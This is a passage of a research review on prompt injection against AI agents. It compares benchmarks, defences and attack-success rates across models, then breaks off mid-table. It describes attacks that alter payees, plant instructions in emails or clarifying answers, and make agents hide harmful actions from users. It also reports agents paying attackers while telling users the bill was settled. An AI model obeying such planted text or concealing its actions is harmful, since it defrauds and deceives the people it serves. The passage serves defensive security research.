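| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 55.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.2% | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.7% | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the attacks, and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. For o3, attack success rose from 1.8% to 34.0%. Each model decided when to ask, so the last column covers different cases for different models, but the pattern was the same in the 68 cases where all ten asked. The agents often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

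The attacker doesn't need to control the user to get text into an answer. Sehwag and colleagues describe three routes:

- The user looks up the answer in a document that the attacker has altered, and passes on more than the missing detail.
- The agent asks in a shared channel, such as a Slack room or an email thread, where somebody else can reply or forge a reply.
- Software between the user and the agent assembles the answer, and the attacker can influence what it puts in.

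ASPI assumes that one of these has already happened, so it can't show how often an answer would be hostile. The first route seems most likely for a person at home, though they would have to paste in a stranger's instruction without noticing it.

### Asking or the channel?

The rise for o3 could have two causes. Having asked a question, the model might have become less careful about everything it read. Or it might have trusted the answer more than an ordinary tool result. The fourth column of the table separates them, because there the agent has asked its question and received an honest answer, but the attack arrives through an ordinary tool. Writing *S* for the attack success rate, the total change is

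*S*(asked, answer) − *S*(complete, tool) = [*S*(asked, tool) − *S*(complete, tool)] + [*S*(asked, answer) − *S*(asked, tool)].

The first bracket is the effect of asking and the second is that of the channel. For o3, counting only the cases where it asked, the sum is −1.2 + 32.5 = 31.3 percentage points. The −1.2 is indistinguishable from zero, so the whole rise came from the channel. For Gemini 3 Flash, asking added 5.0 points and the channel added 28.3. After asking, DeepSeek V3.2 became harder to attack through ordinary tools by 16.1 points, but the channel more than offset this.

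The paper's title attributes the problem to seeking clarification, but its control experiments point mostly to how the answer reaches the agent. Some of this channel effect may come from wording, since the hostile answers were written to fit the agent's question.

How the reply arrives also matters for the robust models. In the table, replies come back as the output of a question tool. When the same kind of reply arrived as an ordinary user message, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the attacker in 58.3% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 51.6%. This is hard to call a fault, because agents are supposed to obey their users. But it suggests that the two models resisted the attacks in the table because they gave the tool's output little authority, rather than because they could recognise a hostile reply.

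Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the Gemini models. Filtering suspicious passages out of answers cut attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.3% to 12.3%, and removing tools that the task didn't seem to need cut it to 19.3%. But the filter also reduced the model's task completion when answers were honest, from 78.7% with no defence to 43.0%.

Sehwag and colleagues think their figures underestimate the risk because real questions often concern several details and take more than one exchange. Their attackers also didn't adapt to the agent's behaviour.

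### Safer ways to ask

If the channel causes most of the harm, a better channel should remove much of it. An agent could restrict its questions to a screen where only the signed-in user can reply, rather than asking in a shared room or by email. That would close the second route and, if the software behind the screen is sound, the third. A user could still copy an answer from a poisoned document. Siegel (2026), in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, advises treating every answer as potentially untrusted, whatever the channel.

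The screen could also accept only structured answers, such as a date, an amount or a choice from the user's saved payees. A date field has no room for an extra instruction, so this should defeat most of the attacks in ASPI, where each question concerned a single detail. Structured answers suit parameter-open requests but wouldn't help much with action-open ones, where the agent may need to know which of several unexpected jobs the user wants done, and why.

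Neither measure helps when the detail itself is false. ASPI's hostile answers contained the right detail plus an added instruction. But a user who copies a thief's account number from a forged bill gives a well-formed answer. Such an answer could even weaken the defences of the first view, since ROPE, for example, would reject the number in an unsigned bill but might accept it in the user's reply. The agent should therefore ask for a source as well as a value, or at least tell the user not to take the number from the bill.

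Asking fewer and better questions would save the user's attention for the ones that matter. Agents don't yet choose their questions well. All ten models in Pochampally's test stopped to ask less often when doing a task than when judging someone else's proposed action, and for one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. (How often agents ask when a user's limits are unclear is a matter for a later section.)

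The form of the question also affects whether the agent goes ahead. Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a plain yes, which doesn't settle a question such as whether to pay a bill now or on Friday. The agent went ahead 97.5% of the time after a simple request for permission, 65.0% after a question that offered an alternative, and 33.3% after a question about timing.

Agents are much better at deciding when to ask if they have clear rules. When a written policy determined whether to ask, the three models Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97% of the time. So a user could tell an agent to ask before any first payment to a new account, and it would probably comply. Most households would get a handful of questions a year, at the moments when a thief's account number is most likely to appear. People would still have to answer carefully. Yan's participants wrote "ask" for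 most of their rules but then approved most of what the assistant proposed.

A system can also help by trying the action first and showing the results. The approval system in *Shall We Approve?* runs a coding agent's command in a sandbox and reports what changed. The typical report is under a kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, and it showed both the overwritten source code and the deleted tables. There, a model reads the report, but a person could too. A trial run is less useful for payments, because it would show money reaching the account on the bill, which is what the user expects to see.

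### What a fair test of oversight would measure

A fair test would count good actions refused as well as bad ones approved, as Hossain and colleagues do. Signal detection theory combines the two errors in a single measure of how well people tell good from bad:

*d′* = *z*(share of unsafe requests refused) − *z*(share of safe requests refused),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who refuses at random scores zero, however often they refuse. In Hossain and colleagues' pooled results, *d′* is about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the organised prompt, so the richer prompts made people more discerning and not just more suspicious. No such figure exists for Anthropic's testers, because only one of their two error rates is public.

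The test would also have to keep bad actions rare. Half the requests were unsafe in Hossain and colleagues' study, and over a third were in Yan's, which keeps people alert. Anthropic's single dangerous command per session is closer to real life. A study over several weeks would be better still, with people using agents for their own errands and seeing a harmless imitation of a bad action once in several hundred prompts.

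*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, covers whether the relevant cues are available, whether people notice them and whether they interpret them correctly. Each failure has a different remedy. If the prompt for a forged bill shows only a name and an amount, the cue is missing and reading more carefully would not help. If the prompt says that the account is new and the user approves without reading, fewer prompts might help. If the user reads it and assumes that the company has changed banks, they need a way to check.

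Some of the bad actions should look ordinary but conflict with what the user wanted, such as a payment to the wrong account. A person alone, a model alone and the two together should each review every bad action, since a person who doesn't help catch dangerous commands might still help a lot in judging what the user intended. For clarifying questions, the test should include cases where the agent failed to ask, and cases where the answer is hostile or mistaken. Afterwards, the researchers could ask people whether they stood by what they had approved, which would separate Yan's inattentive participants from those who just wanted the lounge pass.

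## Do defences hold when the request leaves the action open?

People can review only a few actions carefully, so software has to handle the rest. The four views differ most on whether software can do this when the user has left the action open. Most of the evidence comes from three 2026 benchmarks, AgentPI, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. Their main results come mostly from older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which follow planted instructions far more readily than the newest models do. Comparisons between defences, or between kinds of request, are therefore more informative than the attack rates.

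### AgentPI's five kinds of task

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI (February 2026) because they thought older benchmarks had no context-dependent tasks. It has 200 cases, ten for each combination of five attacks and four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack). Each attack exploits a different way a task can depend on what the agent reads.

| What the agent must do | Example | What the attack changes | Did Progent and MELON stop it? |
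|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool the user named | Check a refund, then move it to savings | The choice of tool | Nearly always |
| Fill in a detail | Send a colleague half the cost of a dinner | The detail, here the total | Often not |
| Act only if a condition holds | Transfer money if the balance is over $5,000 | The apparent facts | Often not |
| Work something out | Find the client who paid most and send a rebate | The conclusion | Often not |
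| Follow a source the user chose | Cancel a payment using a code in its record | What the user seems to have authorised | Nearly always |

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, all on GPT-4o-mini. Four only changed the text of the prompt, and the others were Tool Filter, Task Shield, MELON and Progent. It is unclear how badly the defences did on the three middle rows. They write that even Progent and MELON barely improved on an undefended agent there. But in their summary, attack success seems to be below 50% with a defence and above 70% without one, which would be a worthwhile reduction.

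Progent also cut utility to below 30%. It made the agent about a fifth faster, but only because it refused so many tasks early. With Task Shield, the agent took three times as long as with no defence.

The good result in the last row may not show that defences hold when the request leaves the action open. In the published example, the user lets the agent take a cancellation code from a payment record, and the attacker's text contains an instruction to transfer money. Cancelling a payment doesn't require the transfer tool, so a defence can block the attack by detecting an unnecessary tool, as in the first row. An agent working through a whole to-do list might well need that tool. The example is therefore weak evidence about action-open requests, and outsiders can't check how typical it is because, according to *The Devil is in the Context*, the full dataset isn't public.

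### Why a check on the tool misses a changed payee

As with the forged electricity bill, a list of permitted tools can't catch a changed detail, because the agent uses the same tool to pay the thief as to pay the company.

Some defences, including Progent, can check details too, but they need a trusted value to compare them with. In the dinner example, the user has specified the colleague and the fraction, so a rule can hold the agent to both. But the agent has to get the total from the transaction record, where the attacker has put a false figure. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper on defences outside the model, similarly warns that an injection can lead an agent to set a larger amount without breaking a fixed policy.

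Wang and colleagues suggest letting outside content fill in details but not choose between branches of a task. That would still let the false total through, and it would block legitimate conditional requests, such as booking a hotel only if its rating is above 4. They also suggest checking whether the agent's conclusions follow from what it has read. This might catch the false balance, because in AgentPI's example the same record also contains the true balance. It wouldn't help with a forged bill, where the only account number is the thief's.

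A newer model has the same weakness. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, including whether the attack depends on a condition, whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task, and whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only the details and the final answer. The researchers had a language model rewrite 40 attack cases from AgentDojo's office suite so that each attack was conditional, on topic and limited to details or the answer. They then tested GPT-5.6-Luna on the original and rewritten cases.

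None of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defence. Seven of the rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded with no defence, and eight succeeded with MELON. Three succeeded against a small classifier, and three against PromptArmor, a filter built on a language model. One succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent finished 27.5% of the users' tasks with that defence, compared with 90% with PromptArmor.

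Forty cases is a small sample, but each rewritten case can be compared with its original. With no defence, seven attacks that had failed succeeded after the rewriting, and none changed the other way. If the rewriting made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. But the rewriting could also alter the user's request, so the change in the attack may not explain the whole rise. Some of the successes may have been wrong answers rather than wrong payments, since the category includes both.

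The same researchers looked at which of these properties occur together in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and AgentPI. Of the 144 possible pairings, 19 never occur. The gaps are worst among the less common properties, where 15 of 36 pairings are missing. A defence can therefore do well on several benchmarks without being tested against, for example, an attack that arrives in several pieces and also alters the agent's memory for later tasks.

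### What defences cost on AgentDyn

Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one legitimate outside instruction. Li and colleagues tested ten defences on the benchmark's 60 tasks and 560 attack cases (February 2026). The table shows some of their results. The agent was GPT-4o for every defence shown except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
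|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL scored zero on every measure with all four main models. Its perfect security means little here, because an agent that completes no tasks is also unlikely to complete an attacker's. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed program that CaMeL writes before reading anything. Missing policies may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each suite.

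Prompt Guard 2 does not reduce utility when there is no attack, but under attack, utility falls by two-thirds. When it detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including whatever the user needed.

Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but its row doesn't show what the training achieved. Its developers trained it from Llama 3.3 70B, which finished only 10.0% of the attack-free tasks and followed the attacker in 11.9% of cases. Training against injections shouldn't raise utility from 10% to 55%, and Li and colleagues don't explain the jump. Perhaps the original model had trouble with the test's tool-calling format.

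There are other reasons not to read too much into this result. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded only 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, so their success rate rose more than fourfold on these tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that SecAlign-70B often sent emails when the user had asked it only to read. Model size seems to matter too. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own past failures finished 10% of AgentDyn's attack-free tasks, still more than the Meta SecAlign model of the same size.

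Li and colleagues told all the agents to finish their tasks without asking for confirmation. This probably hurt Progent and DRIFT most, since both can refer a doubtful step to the user. All the attacks used one fixed template. The researchers featured older models partly because newer ones were probably trained on that template, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. AgentDyn is therefore a better test of utility than of security.

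### Attack success by degree of openness

AutoDojo (June 2026) tests security harder. Ma and colleagues compared a fixed attack with an automated attacker that could revise its text six times and learned only whether each attempt had worked. They then split the results by how much the request left open. These are the attack success rates on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

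| Defence | Attack | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| PIGuard | Fixed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | Adaptive | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI | Adaptive | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | Adaptive | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent | Adaptive | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | Adaptive | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
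| ROPE | Adaptive | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

The filters did worst on the requests that left the most to the agent. Ma and colleagues explain that an attack on an open request does not have to look like an instruction. In one of their cases, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed the fixed attack from the bill, which left the agent with nothing to pay. PIGuard let the adaptive version through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

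Progent, DRIFT and ROPE limit actions instead of screening text. On the three models that Ma and colleagues feature, attacks against these defences succeeded at most 11% of the time in every category. Progent did worse on action-open requests with another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where five of 24 attacks succeeded. The rates for Progent and DRIFT may also be too low, because the attacker practised against versions that used a cheaper supporting model.

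Ma and colleagues attribute this security to the fact that Progent and DRIFT initially allow only read-only tools for many action-open requests. This prevents an attacker from getting the agent to pay anyone, but it also prevents the agent from making payments on the user's own to-do list unless the defence later widens the permissions.

The figures for action-open requests on AgentDojo come from only four tasks and 24 attacked cases. PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 of those 24, so even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 74%. Three of the four action-open tasks are also in the Slack suite, while 13 of the 17 fully specified ones are in the travel suite. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded much more often in Slack than in travel, whatever the type of request.

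The overall attack rate for each suite gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that openness made no difference and every case in a suite had that suite's average rate. The mix of suites alone would still produce a gap:

| Fixed attack, no defence, GPT-4o-mini | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, measured | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| AgentDojo, from the mix of suites alone | 69% | 63% | 49% |
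| AgentDyn, measured | 73.7% | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| AgentDyn, from the mix of suites alone | 61% | 52% | 43% |

The mix of suites accounts for less than half of the gap between action-open and fully specified requests, at most about two-fifths on AgentDojo and about a third on AgentDyn. The true share may be smaller, because open requests may themselves make a suite easy to attack.

AgentDyn's daily-life suite doesn't fit the pattern. The undefended GPT-4o-mini agent followed the attacker in over 66% of cases in every category, so a fully specified request gave little protection. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent made much the same tool calls in this suite whatever the user had asked, and so came across a similar amount of planted text. They hypothesise that this explains the result. If so, open requests may be riskier elsewhere partly because they make agents read more, as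 well as because they give outside text more authority.

It is also unclear whether action-open requests are more vulnerable than parameter-open ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDyn, the fixed attack succeeded in 57.0% of action-open cases and 68.3% of parameter-open ones. Fully specified requests were the safest for both models that Ma and colleagues ran on AgentDyn, with attack success rates of 23.6% and 20.6%.

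### Why Progent passes one test and fails the other

Progent reduced utility on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points across the three featured models. On AgentDyn, it reduced utility from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Counting tasks makes these results easier to reconcile. Progent's seven-point loss on AgentDojo is four tasks out of 57, and AgentDojo has four action-open tasks. Progent could therefore have failed every action-open task and still have lost only seven points. Ma and colleagues don't report which tasks it lost, so this may not have happened, but the small loss is no evidence that Progent works on open requests.

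On AgentDyn, Progent cut the number of tasks the GPT-4o-mini agent finished from 28 to 4. An open action can't fully explain the drop, because only 12 of the 60 tasks are action-open, so at least 12 of the 24 lost tasks were parameter-open or fully specified.

AgentDyn's tasks are also about twice as long, at 7.1 steps on average compared with 3.5, and each step is another chance to block something legitimate. A rough calculation suggests that length explains little. If each step independently survives Progent's checks with probability *s*, an agent that would otherwise finish a task of *n* steps still finishes it with probability *sⁿ*. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, Progent kept 63.2/66.7, or about 95%, of the undefended agent's utility, so

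*s* ≈ 0.95^(1/3.5) ≈ 0.985.

At that rate, Progent would keep about 90% of utility over 7.1 steps and finish about 42% of AgentDyn's tasks. It finished 6.7%, which implies an *s* of about 0.76. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they surely aren't, but it suggests that Progent wrongly blocked about 1.5% of steps on AgentDojo and 24% on AgentDyn. AgentDyn's individual steps must therefore have been harder to authorise.

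Li and colleagues think this is because AgentDyn offers more tools, which makes it harder for Progent to choose the right permissions. Its mistakes then build up until it has blocked almost every useful tool. *ActGuard* (2026), which introduces a defence that audits each action before it runs, similarly argues that AgentDojo's tasks take only a few steps, so an agent can predict them fairly accurately. Limits based on those predictions therefore rarely block anything legitimate.

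A stronger model can reduce the loss of utility. Li and colleagues found that an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about half its utility with Progent, scoring 25.0% compared with 51.7% without it.

Progent's low utility on AgentDyn didn't always come with good security. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o-mini agent with Progent met the fixed attacker's goal in 15.2% of cases and finished the user's task in only 11.4%. The 11% ceiling on attack success for these defences therefore holds on AgentDojo but not on AgentDyn, the harder benchmark.

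### What is left of the first view

This counts heavily against deriving a plan or a list of tools from the request and holding the agent to it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that even harmless unexpected events can make a fixed plan fail, since an agent may repeat the same failing call without ever finishing. But allowing the plan to change isn't enough, because Progent and DRIFT already allow this and still lost much of their utility.

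The results are weaker evidence against the principle that authority has to come from the user. ROPE applies that principle to the values in an action and leaves the agent free to change its plan. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran a dozen defences in a separate set of AgentDyn tests and also found zero utility for CaMeL and very little for Progent. The table combines these results with Ma and colleagues' and shows how many of the 60 attack-free tasks each agent finished.

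| Study and agent | No defence | Progent | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 4 | 26 |
| Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 1 | 15 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 3 | 18 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41 | 4 | 27 |

With ROPE, attacks succeeded in less than 5% of cases in both studies. The agent kept most of its usefulness but lost about a third of the tasks in three of the four rows. The two studies' results for the same agent model differ by eight tasks, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

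The tasks that ROPE stops agents from completing may be the ones people most want to delegate. AgentDyn includes a request, which Ma and colleagues label action-open, to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it by following the instructions on the bill. ROPE blocked a legitimate payment for a similar request in its developers' tests.

Two newer defences seem to preserve more of the agent's utility. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent can propose any action. A language model then fills in a fixed form about the action, noting for example whether a detail came from an untrusted source. Ordinary software decides whether to allow the action, using rules that a solver has already checked for gaps and contradictions. Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov consistently reduced attack success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with several models while preserving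 utility, and clearly outperformed existing defences.

Wang, Liu and colleagues instead had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program around the agent, keeping versions that stopped more attacks without losing much utility. With GPT-4o-mini, the version they selected finished 28 of the 60 tasks, one more than the original program, and cut attack success from 50.4% to 3.0%. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same version cut attack success from 32.1% to 0.9% without any changes, but finished 39 tasks instead of 41.

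These results are promising, but both defences had help that a new user's agent would lack. ActGov's developers build its rules partly from harmless example tasks and from attacks that got through. Wang, Liu and colleagues improved their program using results from AgentDyn itself. Either defence may therefore rely on details of the test, such as the fact that this shop asks for a code before it changes a password. A defence that works well with one model also may not work well with another. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent using GPT-4o-mini finished 26 tasks with ActGuard, almost as many as with no defence. The agent using Qwen finished only six with ActGuard, compared with 41 with no defence.

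### A test that could settle the dispute

The most important missing figure is utility broken down by how open the request is. Ma and colleagues break down attack success this way, but they report utility only by suite. Readers therefore can't tell whether the tasks lost under ROPE were the open ones, or whether Progent failed every action-open task on AgentDojo.

A better test would write the same job in several ways. For an electricity bill, the versions might be:

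- **Fully specified:** pay $84.20 to this account.
- **Parameter-open:** pay the bill attached to this email.
- **Action-open:** do what this email from the electricity company asks.

Every version would use the same email, tools and correct payment. Each should also require the agent to read the email, perhaps by having the user ask for a summary. Otherwise the fully specified version might look safer only because the agent never saw the attack.

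Each version should come in two forms, one in which the agent can plan every step and one in which the bank unexpectedly asks for a code. For a given defence, let *U* be utility without an attack. The cost of openness is then

*U*(fully specified, predictable) − *U*(action-open, predictable),

and the cost of surprises is

*U*(fully specified, predictable) − *U*(fully specified, surprise).

Running the same versions without a defence would show how much of each performance loss comes from the agent itself. AgentDyn can't separate the two losses because all of its tasks require replanning.

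The attacks should include both a changed account number and an added command, and the attacker should be able to adapt. In the action-open version, the sender might also ask for something a supplier has no right to decide, such as a change to the user's other regular payments. Researchers should also check that a defended agent can still do what the attacker wants when the user asks for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues appear to have measured this for AgentDyn's 28 attacker goals. With GPT-4o-mini, the undefended agent completed all 28, compared with 24 with ROPE, 18 with Progent and 13 with CaMeL. Some of the apparent security of Progent and CaMeL may therefore come from stopping the agent from doing these tasks even when the user asks for them.

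The agent should be free to ask a simulated user questions, with each one counted against the agent. Defence developers shouldn't see the test's shops, banks and websites beforehand. The test would also need many more tasks. Reliably distinguishing 60% utility from 50% takes nearly 400 tasks in each group if the groups are unrelated, though using matched versions of the tasks would reduce that number.

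If a defence such as ROPE kept nearly all its utility on the action-open versions and still stopped the changed account number, the main objection to the first view would fail. If utility fell only when the bank asked for a code, developers could keep the principle and work on how plans change. But if utility fell as requests became more open, even when every step was predictable, the rule about authority would be the cause. The second view would then have the better case, provided its own defences could stop the changed account number in the same test. None of these three sets of AgentDyn results includes ARGUS, the second view's most developed example.

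## Do better models remove the problem?

The newest models resist injections much better than the older models tested for most of the AgentDyn and AutoDojo results. Some people conclude that the problem will fade, because a capable enough agent will recognise a planted request, as a careful human assistant would. Others reply that an agent, however capable, often lacks the evidence to tell whether a request was planted.

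OpenAI's browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas is a good example for the optimists. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found in its own testing. An email in the user's inbox hid an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent found the email and sent the resignation. No competent assistant would do that, and after a security update the agent noticed the instruction and asked the user what to do. But some attacks could fool even a competent assistant, who might, for example, pay a convincing forged bill.

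### A public contest with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

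Participants played attackers who joined a conversation after a user had given an agent an ordinary task. They wrote text for one fixed place, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement, and the agent then worked for one more turn. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as shopping or health services, 15 involved coding, and eight had the agent operate a screen. The attacker's goal was always related to the task. In one scenario, the user asked for any urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

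In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. A language model checked the agent's final reply, and the attempt failed if the reply revealed the injection or the harmful action. This is realistic because most users read the reply and not the log of tool calls. The user with the contract deadline would have seen a normal summary.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but agents took the harmful action more often than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 hid only 23.7% of its harmful actions, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. When the agent didn't hide the action, the user might have noticed it, though perhaps too late.

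The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 13% of the 67,634 that were submitted. Participants presumably submitted the attacks that seemed to have worked, so neither figure is the obvious one to use.

The contest showed only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but with so few models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on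 Kimi 4.8%. The link looks stronger among Anthropic's models, where the rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. They conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

Someone who expects better models to help could fairly object that a science test doesn't measure discernment, and that most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, the one model tested both ways. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks on it, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without.

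In the replay, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who gets past the most robust model can therefore probably use the same attack on many others.

### Why one model has several attack rates

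In 2026, the technology site VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, more than 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. On attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the same model failed 0.5% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 5.5% when the attacker had 15, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In a coding test that allowed an adaptive attacker 200 attempts per scenario, the failure rate was 2.09%, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026).

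These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, show how much the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards can matter. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that last figure to 57.1%.

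The reported success rate also depends on what is counted. In one of its browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded. If exactly one attempt had succeeded in each environment, the reported rate would have been 1%, even though the attacker had compromised every environment.

Meta's test results for LlamaFirewall measure the guardrails and not the model behind them, as VentureBeat rightly points out. LlamaFirewall combines two checks that run outside the model, and Meta reports that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

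With Opus 5, Anthropic's browser agent had an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Part of the difference from the 31% may come from protections around the model rather than the new model itself, because the 31% excludes safeguards, while The Decoder describes the new result as one for Anthropic's own software. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

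Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, puts the success rate of injection attacks at roughly zero when Opus 5 is combined with injection probes and auto mode. This supports using layers of defence as well as better models.

### Newer models on similar tests

Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks allows the closest comparison between developers. Because the collection is fixed, the attacker doesn't adapt to the model. Each figure below is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

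| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Who published the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

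The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan's own results come from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a new public record of safety tests, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic's newest models came close behind the two Gemini models.

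The table's rows are not closely comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol has two different rates. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, and Anthropic presumably used a different selection or set-up. On OpenAI's version, Astra's rate is a little under a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the same proportion held on Anthropic's version, Astra would score about 6%, still roughly three times Opus 5's rate. OpenAI also ran Astra with safeguards on.

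Still, the drop from 20% or more to about 2% between leading models of the same year is too large to be an artifact of the test method. But attacks usually succeed within 15 attempts against both Nemotron and Kimi, recent models that anyone can download and run. A person who builds a home agent on one of them doesn't benefit from the progress at Anthropic or Google.

Developers may also have learned from the test's own attacks. After the public contest, Gray Swan gave AI companies the attacks that participants had tried on their models. Sharing them was a sensible way to improve security, but a model trained on them could do better against similar attacks than against unfamiliar ones. Gray Swan now keeps its test items private, which reduces this problem.

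### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At the contest's lowest rate, *p* = 0.005, this gives the attacker about a 5% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

Independence is a strong assumption that can be checked against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures used here, which come from a set of especially strong attacks.

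| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
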